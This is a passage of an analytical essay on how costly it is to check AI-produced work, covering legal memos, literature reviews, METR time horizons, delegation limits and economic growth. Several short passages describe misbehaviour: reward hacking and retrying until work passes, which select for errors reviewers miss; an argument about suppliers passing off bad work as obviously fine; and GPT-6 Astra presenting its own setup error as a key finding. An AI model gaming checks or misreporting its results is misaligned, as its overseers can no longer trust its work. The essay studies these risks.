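| It is easy to rank answers by quality | Sizes give a ranking | Two decent memos may be hard to rank |

The last property matters mainly when a machine generates many candidates and keeps the best. For a person who checks one draft at a time, speed and accuracy matter most.

### What makes a check expensive

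Checking some tasks requires redoing much of the work. Wei gives the example of a data-processing program, where following someone else's code and confirming that it works can take as long as writing it. In that case the review share, the time spent checking divided by the time needed to do the work, is about 1.

Other checks are slow because they depend on later events. Wei points out that anyone can propose a new diet in a minute, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population. Hiring more checkers doesn't shorten the wait. The same is true of business strategy. A chief executive who followed wrong advice from the consultants misled by GPT-4 might have taken years to find out that it was wrong.

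Experts may also disagree about what counts as good work, as GDPval's graders often did. If a second opinion contradicts the first, the firm has to pay for a third or choose between the two.

A few errors can be hard to find among many correct details. Suppose an essay makes 100 factual claims and each takes two minutes to check. If one claim is false and the checker rejects the essay on finding it, the check takes about 100 minutes on average. If every claim is true, it takes 200 minutes. Good work can therefore take longer to check than bad work, because the checker can reject an essay after finding one error but has to check every claim before accepting it.

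### Legal citations

The associate in the opening example spent three hours checking each memo. Suppose a memo cites 20 cases, and it takes one minute to look up whether a case exists and eight minutes to read enough of it to judge whether it supports the memo's point. Of the three hours, the lookups then take 20 minutes and the reading takes 160.

Software can already do the lookups well. If it did all of them, the review share would fall from 75% to 67%. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, ten memos would take about 35 hours instead of 38, compared with 40 by hand. This would solve the best-known problem with legal AI, but the gain is small and many errors would remain. In 42% of the court matters in the public tracker of AI hallucinations, the filing cited a real authority for a claim that the authority doesn't support, and a lookup wouldn't catch that error.

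Even the full three hours of checking cover only the cases the memo cites. The memo may leave out a decision that goes against the client, and the associate can find such an omission only by searching the case law again, which is most of the original job.

### Literature reviews

Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, found the same problem of omission in academic work. They compared six versions of a review on how food systems change, a subject they know well, drawing on a pool of 280 papers. The language model chose the papers for one version, and the researchers chose them for another. The two selections overlapped by only 20%.

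The same model with the same prompt then wrote two very different reviews. The one based on its own selection was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' selection was critical and paid attention to power, though nobody had asked for either slant. Both read well at first glance, and Lahlou and colleagues noticed the gaps and biases only when they read more closely. Editing expanded the second version from about 1,500 words to more than 3,300.

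By a rough calculation, properly checking an AI literature review could take half to three-quarters as long as writing one by hand. Suppose a researcher working by hand screens 280 papers at two minutes each, reads 40 of them for half an hour each and writes for ten hours, for a total of about 39 hours. Checking whether an AI review describes its 40 papers fairly would take 20 hours. Checking whether it also chose the right 40 would mean screening the whole pool, bringing the total to about 29 hours. Neither check would reveal an important paper missing from the pool.

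Lahlou and colleagues conclude that AI can widen and improve a review, but saves less time than people expect. Better prompts can fix most of the faults, but noticing them takes expertise that comes from reading the literature, which is the work AI was supposed to reduce. The study covers one subject, and the people who judged the reviews had also chosen one of the two sets of papers. The low overlap shows that selection matters a great deal, but not that the researchers' selection was better.

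### Open-ended research

Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In the November round, Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

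By that standard the acceptance rate is zero, and under the GDPval formulas the models would only waste the reviewer's time. But a person can repair a draft, and the time saved then depends on how much work is left. Suppose a task takes eight hours by hand and reviewing the draft takes two. If the missing 35% of requirements account for 35% of the work, reviewing and finishing the draft takes 4.8 hours. If they account for 80% of the work, it takes 8.4 hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

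Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

Such work is slow to check because the write-up may not reveal mistakes in the experiment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A reader would have to look at the runs to discover that this seemingly interesting result was a setup error.

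Using another model to do the checking is risky for these tasks. In the November test, models preferred their own output to better human work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which evaluates research papers written by AI agents, also concludes that its automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own.

Epoch's results make AI look slightly worse than it is. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, so Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test and now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will fail most of the remaining tasks.

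### Is checking easier than doing in general?

Many people would call these cases exceptions, because checking usually seems easier than doing. Most computer scientists believe a precise version of this. They think that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, can't be solved quickly.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the class NP can't show that checking is easy in general, because it contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

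One reply is that people who delegate work don't need to judge every possible answer. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one less than a hair's breadth over, they can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who wants a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop.

Wentworth answers that this works only if the supplier is cooperative. A supplier who wants to pass off bad work will look for an answer that seems obviously fine, so the customer won't know to send it back. Wentworth adds that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

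The commenter who raised the sand example also argues that delegation often needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. They add that a specific security flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, even though it is hard to confirm that a program has none, so one AI system could look for flaws in another's work. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for malicious code that appears innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

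Wentworth thinks this is weak evidence, because people would mostly miss the flaws that are too hard to recognise. Another commenter objects that a system that only points out problems never shows that none are left.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that the question of whether checking is generally easy explains most of a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. If it were, people could safely delegate almost anything.

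Some errors in AI work are accidental, while others have been selected because they get past the checker. Invented citations are mostly accidental, and a lookup finds them. Reward hacking and retrying until something passes both select for convincing mistakes, even without any intent to deceive. A reviewer's catch rate on first drafts may therefore overestimate the share of errors they would catch in drafts that have been through either process.

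### Making a check cheaper

In another example from the same discussion, confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes means factoring it, unless the supplier also provides the primes. Checking an answer can therefore take less work when the supplier includes extra information with it.

The AI tool could quote the passage it relies on from each case in the legal memo. Suppose this cuts the reading from eight minutes a case to three, and software does the lookups. Checking a memo then takes one hour instead of three, and ten memos at 80% reliability take 18 hours instead of 38. The tool might quote a sentence that the court qualifies two pages later, so the associate should still read some cases in full.

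*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) reviewed studies of people making decisions with AI advice and argued that an explanation is useful only if it lets people verify the answer. Most explanations in those studies didn't allow this, which would explain why people with AI advice and explanations so rarely did better than both the AI alone and people alone. Fok and Weld also think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

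Another approach is to write down the requirements before the work starts. A rule that at least 99% of runs must return an answer would have exposed GPT-6 Astra's setup error in seconds. But someone would have had to think of that rule in advance, and describing everything a program should do can take as long as writing the program.

Answer keys also make checking easier, but many are incomplete. In Wei's example, the task is to name a Dutch footballer. A checker could confirm many right answers from a list of famous players, but would have to look up the obscure ones.

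Splitting work into steps helps if each step leaves something to check. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. A reviewer can use such a ledger to trace a suspicious number without reconstructing the analysis. Maier calls the agents reliable checkers when they run the code, but this is evidence about AI reviewers, not people.

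As with software tests, whether an aid is worth building depends mostly on how often people will use it. If it takes *B* hours to build and saves *d* hours per check, it recovers the build time after *B*/*d* checks. An aid that took 40 hours to build, roughly the effort behind one FrontierCode task, and cut the review of a GDPval-style draft from 109 minutes to 11 would recover that time after 25 drafts. A company that produces the same kind of report every week would reach 25 drafts in six months. For a one-off strategy paper, reading the draft carefully would be quicker than building an aid.

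### Does AI improve fastest where checking is cheap?

Tasks with Wei's five properties are also the easiest to train AI on, and Wei expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. If Wei is right, reliability will improve fastest on tasks where easy checks and retries could already compensate for unreliable AI.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most benchmarks that are easy to verify. But nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify, as Wei also notes, so we can't judge from them how AI does on other tasks.

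A better test is to compare one model on both kinds of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems whose answers a computer can check. The same model met 65% of Epoch's requirements. The scales differ, but a model that solves nearly all of these research-level problems and can't reliably set up a pilot experiment fits Wei's law well.

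Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that research from an experiment with 936 AI agents was rigorous but less novel than people's. A reviewer can test rigour by running the code, but judging novelty requires knowing what others have done.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. There is clearly a gap, but it is less clear that it is growing. If the two rounds of Epoch's tasks are comparable, Claude Fable improved from 65% to 82% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, in reports less than a month apart. On GDPval, which people also judge, the acceptance rate for OpenAI's models rose from 39% to 85% in well under a year. A model that scores 98% on a maths test has almost no room to improve on it, so test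 scores may show the gap closing even if it is widening on unsolved problems.

Other factors matter besides ease of checking. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation and audio, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for the best model, Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval. In both tests people compare the AI's work with a professional's, so the gap between GPT-5.5's two scores must come mostly from something other than ease of checking, such as the kinds of file involved or the size of the projects.

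A clear score doesn't guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had recently published and the models hadn't seen. The models could measure their progress exactly, but even with thousands of dollars of computing they achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain. This may still be consistent with Wei's law, since testing each idea required an expensive experiment, so the check was neither fast nor easy to repeat. It may also mean that models are short of good ideas, which better checks wouldn't fix.

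Commercial incentives could produce the same pattern even if training did not. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. Companies have good reason to improve the products that customers already find useful.

Wei's law looks right as a tendency. AI performance on work that is hard to check lags behind, but it is also improving quickly. The kind of error that remains seems to be changing most. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder to find. At the law firm, the invented cases would disappear first, leaving the associate with the errors that take eight minutes of reading to detect.

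## How task length changes the cost of checking

The law firm's memos each take four hours to write, but agents now get jobs that would take a person days. An AI's work is worth reviewing only if its chance of being acceptable is higher than the review share. Agents are less likely to get long tasks right, and the review share may rise or fall with length, depending on what the reviewer has to look at.

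### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known evidence on task length is METR's 50% time horizon. METR first measures how long each task takes people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. The tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* range from spotting a shell script among four file names, which takes three seconds, to jobs of around 30 hours. METR had to estimate the times for 21 of the 169 tasks.

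Agents then attempt each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*))).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average *β* at about 0.6. At that value, an agent succeeds on 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon and on 35% of tasks twice as long.

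In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview, Rein says METR chose tasks that a program can score partly because it is very hard to write code that can tell whether, for example, a piece of fiction is any good. METR's time horizon therefore describes work that is unusually easy to check.

### What a time horizon does not mean

In its 2026 clarifications, METR describes an agent's horizon as the amount of human labour that the agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

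People can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than 16 hours. For the hard-to-check tasks that METR says need 98% reliability, its curve puts the same agent's limit at about 11 minutes.

Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Task length may not predict difficulty for every kind of work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although jobs that pay more should usually take longer.

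Agents also do worse on messy tasks. METR scored its tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources or real-time coordination, and each feature lowered success by about eight percentage points for tasks of the same length. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. METR would score writing a good research paper as having between nine and 15 of them.

### The latest figures

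| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | – |

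The ranges are wide because METR had few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite used for Mythos Preview take people 16 hours or longer, so METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

METR's November update adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at a working week and reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. But the times humans would take on the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the working-week figure is rough.

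The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is also unclear how much harder longer tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

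Horizons are much shorter in ordinary work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two results, plotted at the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Faisal reports that Naam's adjusted estimate for OpenAI at 80% success is also 16 minutes. Naam's estimate for Google is nine minutes.

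### Why success falls with length

If an agent can do a day's work, it is not obvious why it can't do two days' work by doing that twice. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every stretch of the task that would take a person a minute. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

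*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting one day's work right has a 25% chance of getting two days' work right. The agent's 80% horizon, the longest task it can complete with an 80% chance of success, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon.

Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps and that failing any one step fails the whole task, which would mean that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. The professionals METR timed succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. If they had failed at a constant rate over time, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for four half-lives, and 12 hours is eight.) People's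 higher success rate may come partly from averaging over people of different ability.

Gus Hamilton then tested a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long parts last:

*p*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If the shape *k* is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepts that Hamilton is probably right in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

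OpenAI's figures also fit Hamilton's curve better than the half-life model. If agents complete 46% of tasks in the shorter range, the half-life model predicts 21% for tasks twice as long, and Hamilton's curve predicts 31%. The measured rate was 35%. However, researchers choose which long tasks to delegate and may pick ones that suit the agents.

It isn't clear why the risk declines. Agents may make their worst mistakes early, for example by misreading the task, and have an easier time once they have started correctly. But the same pattern would appear if some tasks were easier than others for their length, because the agents that hadn't failed after several hours would mostly be working on the easy ones. GPT-5 always succeeded on some of METR's tasks and always failed on others, so differences in difficulty probably explain at least part of the decline.

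The curves differ most at very high reliability. To succeed 98% of the time, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would be limited to tasks of about 70 minutes under the half-life model, 27 minutes under METR's logistic curve and 7 minutes under Hamilton's. The logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

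### The longest task worth delegating

These curves give a rough limit on how long a task can be before delegating it stops saving time. If running the model costs nothing and an expert redoes failed attempts by hand, the break-even rule is that *p*(*t*) must exceed the review share, *r*. Under the half-life model this means 2^(−*t*/*h*) > *r*, or

*t* < *h* log₂(1/*r*).

Under Hamilton's curve, the limit is *h* × (log₂(1/*r*))^(1/*k*). The table gives each limit as a multiple of the agent's 50% horizon.

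| Review share | Half-life model | Hamilton's curve | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.1 | 15 | 55 |
| 27% (GDPval average) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

When checking takes very little time compared with doing the work, it can be worth delegating tasks that an agent will nearly always fail. How long these tasks can be is very uncertain, because the curves differ by a factor of ten where there is hardly any data. If checking takes 80% as long as the work, only tasks much shorter than the agent's time horizon are worth delegating.

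At GDPval's review share, the curves give similar limits on the length of task an agent could usefully attempt, and the choice of horizon affects the limit far more than the choice of curve. The limit is about 75 to 125 hours for an agent with a 40-hour horizon. It is between four and seven hours with the horizon of a little over two hours implied by OpenAI's internal data.

Delegating a task saves the expert a share of time equal to *p*(*t*) − *r*. With a review share *r* of 27%, the expert saves 23% on a task exactly as long as the horizon, where *p*(*t*) is 50%, and almost no time on a task near the limit.

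Under the half-life model, doubling the horizon doubles the length of the longest task worth delegating. To get the same increase from faster reviews, review time would have to fall from 27% to about 7% of the time the expert would need to do the task. But faster reviews also save more time on every task already worth delegating. A longer horizon alone cannot save the expert more than 73% of the work, because review still takes the other 27%.

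The assumption that the model is free doesn't always hold. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers spend up to \$23,000 a day on coding agents.

More seriously, the formula ignores errors that the reviewer misses, so these limits are only an illustration. Suppose the reviewer misses one failed attempt in ten, and each miss wastes ten times as much time as the task itself takes. With a review share of 27%, delegating now requires a success rate of at least 62%, and under the half-life model the limit falls from 1.9 horizons to 0.7. With a review share of 3%, the limit falls from 5.1 horizons to 1.0. A quick check therefore justifies delegating tasks that are very unlikely to succeed only if it also catches nearly all the failures.

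The same calculation gives METR's 98% as the agent's required success rate if the review share is 27%, the reviewer misses half of all failures, and each missed failure costs about 70 times as much as the task.

### Does the review share change with length?

So far *r* has been fixed, but checking a longer task may take an expert a larger or smaller share of the time needed to do it. The next table compares three possibilities for an agent with an eight-hour horizon, using the half-life model and again ignoring escaped errors.

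| How checking time grows | Possible example | Longest task worth delegating | Limit if the agent never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 27% of the task | Reading a report line by line | 15 hours | None |
| Always 30 minutes | Measuring how fast a program runs | 54 hours | None |
| 10% of a one-hour task, 20% of a two-hour task, and so on | Code whose parts all affect one another | 6 hours | 10 hours |

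Checking time can stay the same as tasks get longer if the reviewer looks only at the result. Machine-checked mathematics comes close to this. For one 199-page OpenAI paper, the reviewer needs to read only a nine-line formal statement. But if every check takes half an hour, tasks that a person could do in less than half an hour aren't worth delegating.

The review share rises with task length if errors come from how parts fit together. Ten parts have 45 pairs that could conflict, and 20 parts have 190. If a reviewer has to consider every pair, checking eventually takes longer than doing the work, however good the agent is. In the table, a perfect agent would raise the limit only from six hours to ten.

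Real tasks probably mix all three. A developer can run the same test suite on a large change as on a small one, but has to read more code and think about more interactions. GDPval's 27% is an average over tasks of different lengths, so it can't show which effect is strongest. METR says converting time horizons into a speedup would require measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, for tasks of different lengths and agents with different horizons. It suggests using screen recordings or code editor logs.

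METR also expects a longer horizon to reduce human work less than it might appear to. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. If each takes 50% longer, total intervention time falls by only a quarter, and if each takes twice as long, it doesn't fall at all.

The review share also depends on who reviews the work. METR measures tasks by how long they take someone new to the project. When METR timed fixes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A fix that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. If the maintainer needs 30 minutes to review the agent's version, the review share is between 31% and 113%, compared with 6% when measured against the contractor's time. Agents with long horizons may therefore help most with unfamiliar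 code, where the user is also least able to judge the result.

### Checking long work in steps

A reviewer can divide a long task into steps and check each one before the agent continues. Suppose an agent with an eight-hour horizon gets a task that would take an expert 32 hours. The review share is 27%, and the expert redoes any failed step by hand. The table gives the expert's total time under the half-life model, with and without an extra ten minutes per step for writing instructions and handing over the work.

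| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Expert's time | Expert's time with handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 32 hours | 6% | 38.6 hours | 38.8 hours |
| 8 of 4 hours | 71% | 18.0 hours | 19.3 hours |
| 32 of 1 hour | 92% | 11.3 hours | 16.6 hours |
| 192 of 10 minutes | 99% | 9.1 hours | 41.1 hours |

Delegating the whole 32-hour task at once wastes more than six hours. Splitting it into one-hour steps saves about half of the expert's time, even with handovers, because a mistake spoils one hour of work instead of all 32. If the steps are too short, the expert spends more time giving instructions than the agent saves.

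Hamilton's curve gives a similar pattern but smaller savings, with 19.7 hours for 32 steps, including handovers. An agent with a declining risk of failure does relatively badly on short tasks, and this may also apply to the steps. Starting afresh at each step loses progress if the risk falls because the agent has worked out how to approach the problem, but loses nothing if the risk falls only because some tasks are easier.

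The savings come from checking the steps, not from splitting the task. Under the half-life model, eight unchecked four-hour steps have the same 6% chance of all succeeding as the undivided task. Under Hamilton's curve, if each step is a fresh start, splitting the task without checks lowers the chance from 20% to 3%.

Checking in steps can also let more errors into the finished work. Suppose the expert misses one failure in ten. If the agent does the 32-hour task in one go, it fails 94% of the time. The expert usually notices and does the whole task by hand, so about 9% of finished tasks contain an error the expert missed. If the expert instead checks the work in 32 one-hour steps, they keep most of the agent's work, and 23% of finished tasks contain at least one missed error. Shorter pieces may be easier to check thoroughly, which would lower that figure, and testing the whole product at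 the end could catch some of the remaining errors.

A larger problem is that many long tasks don't divide into steps that a reviewer can judge separately. METR deliberately excludes work that splits easily, so it counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Anyone could check those answers one by one. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what the agent has already tried. To check the seventh fix, the reviewer has to understand the previous six, so the review share for that step could be far higher than 27%.

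METR's results also can't show how much agents would gain from feedback between steps, because none of the tasks described in its clarifications involve repeated exchanges with a person. In METR's example, an AI with a three-year horizon could be one that completes a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that needs no feedback.

Some errors are also invisible at the step where they happen. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low. A reviewer checking the setup before the runs came back would probably have seen nothing wrong.

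## Whether checking limits growth across the economy

By GDPval's figures, an expert who reviews every output can work at most about 3.7 times as fast, even with a flawless AI. The gain across a whole economy would be smaller, because an economy also includes a lot of work that AI doesn't speed up. The gain would be larger if firms left some outputs unreviewed, as some already do.

### What full review would allow

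Suppose AI speeds up the tasks that fill half of all working time by a factor of 3.7, with a person reviewing every output. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 63.5 hours, with 50 for the tasks AI doesn't help with and 13.5 for the rest. Output per hour therefore rises by a factor of 100/63.5, or about 1.6. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 4.6% a year on top of other growth.

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Electricity, engines, computers and the internet all arrived in that period without changing the long-run rate. Adding the gain from AI would raise growth to nearly 7% a year, so incomes would double in under 11 years instead of 35.

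Some definitions of transformative AI require much faster output growth, of 20% to 30% a year. Full review makes that hard to sustain. If AI made all work 3.7 times as fast over ten years, total growth would be about 16% a year. The same change in five years would push growth above 30%, but only until everyone had the tools. To sustain that growth afterward, either reviews would have to keep getting faster or AI would have to speed up invention.

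The illustration assumes that half of all working time resembles GDPval's well-specified office tasks, that the AI's work is always acceptable, and that people use the hours they save just as productively. At the 2.3-fold speedup estimated for GPT-5.5 when it gets one try at each task, output per hour rises by 39%, or 3.4% a year.

In this example, the half of the work that AI doesn't speed up limits output more than review does. Output per hour rises 1.6-fold with review, and would double if AI did its half instantly and nobody checked it. If AI also sped up the other half, still with full review, output per hour would rise 3.7-fold.

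### The slowest step

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory describes this kind of constraint in processes where one bad part can ruin the whole product. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs ten steps and each has a 90% chance of being done right, only about 35% of products come out right. If machines did nine of the steps perfectly, 90% would come out right, and the last step would cause every remaining failure.

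Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers who hand some steps to machines have more time for the others and can do them better. Automation therefore makes the remaining steps more valuable and can raise workers' incomes. Checking could be one of those steps. A lawyer who no longer drafts memos can spend longer checking each one, unless there are so many more memos that they use up the time saved.

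Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a similar idea to the amount of work done. They assume that having more of one task makes up poorly for having less of another, and measure this with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, of 0.3. (At zero, it wouldn't make up for it at all.) If machines could do tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changed, GDP would grow by a factor of

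(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Cognitive work is an estimated third of GDP, and making it unlimited and free would raise GDP by about 19%.

Their model can also show how much review matters. The table compares unlimited cognitive work with cognitive work that is only 3.7 times as fast because people review all of it, keeping the amount of machinery and buildings fixed.

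| | GDP gain with full review | GDP gain with unlimited work and no review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes jobs | 18% | 19% |
| Workers move to where they add most | 31% | 48% |

If nobody changes jobs, review barely reduces economic output, because a shortage of other kinds of work already limits it. Review reduces output more if office workers can move to other jobs. The second row assumes they would be as good at those jobs as the people who already do them, so the real effect is probably between the two cases.

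Over longer periods, machines take over more tasks and help invent better machines. Jones and Tonetti simulate this with two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their previous trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Growth then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

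Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti suppose, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040 as a result. But Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about the speed of AI progress. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

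Checking could be one of the tasks that always need people. Catalini and colleagues call it the ultimate weak link, and argue that even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that needed human oversight would prevent explosive growth. But by Jones and Tonetti's formula, GDP would rise about sevenfold if checking made up 1% of GDP and everything else became unlimited. It would rise further if people moved from other jobs into checking. A permanent need for human checking would eventually limit growth, but that limit could be far above today's output.

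### Work that is too expensive to check

Catalini and colleagues are at least as worried that firms will stop checking. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of checking it is an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the result shows whether the work was good, divided by the expert's experience. A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker, and checks the output only when checking costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. These two conditions divide all work into four regimes.

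| Regime | AI cheaper than a worker? | Checking affordable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | Code whose errors a compiler finds in milliseconds |
| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | A fund whose steady returns hide the risk of a rare, huge loss |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking tap |
| Pure tacit zone | No | No | Building trust between two feuding communities |

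In the runaway risk zone, firms use the output anyway. The fund may look excellent for years, and its investors discover the hidden risk only when the fund loses money.

The equations imply that as computing power grows without limit, AI becomes cheaper than people at every task, while people's experience still limits the share of work they can afford to check. People gain that experience by doing the work. Under the same equations, if automation halves the time they spend on it and no training makes up the difference, their experience eventually halves and checking costs twice as much, while faster feedback, more training or a larger budget for checking would let people afford to check more work.

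But much of this result comes from the assumptions. In the equations, computing power lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of human checking, so the gap is bound to widen. Catalini and colleagues also take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and they don't estimate the size of the gap from data.

Catalini and colleagues' formula for the cost of checking probably overstates the cost of delay. An investor who waits ten years to see whether a start-up succeeds doesn't spend ten years checking it. They reply that the expert is responsible for the outcome the whole time. That responsibility is a real cost, but one expert can be responsible for many outcomes at once.

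The model's most important assumption is that unchecked AI work adds nothing to useful output, and that some of it does harm. This assumption makes checking a cap on growth, and it seems too strong. Experts rated GPT-5.5's work at least as good as a professional's about 85% of the time, and that work would have some value even unreviewed. The software company that doubled its output was merging almost a third of its changes without human review by the end. Unchecked work is worth using whenever its benefits exceed the harm from its errors.

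The model is more convincing as a warning about how people measure growth. Catalini and colleagues expect recorded output to rise sharply while hidden losses build up. If they are right, a shortage of checking may not slow GDP for some years, and the growth figures will overstate how much better off people are.

### Effort that grows with the novel part of the work

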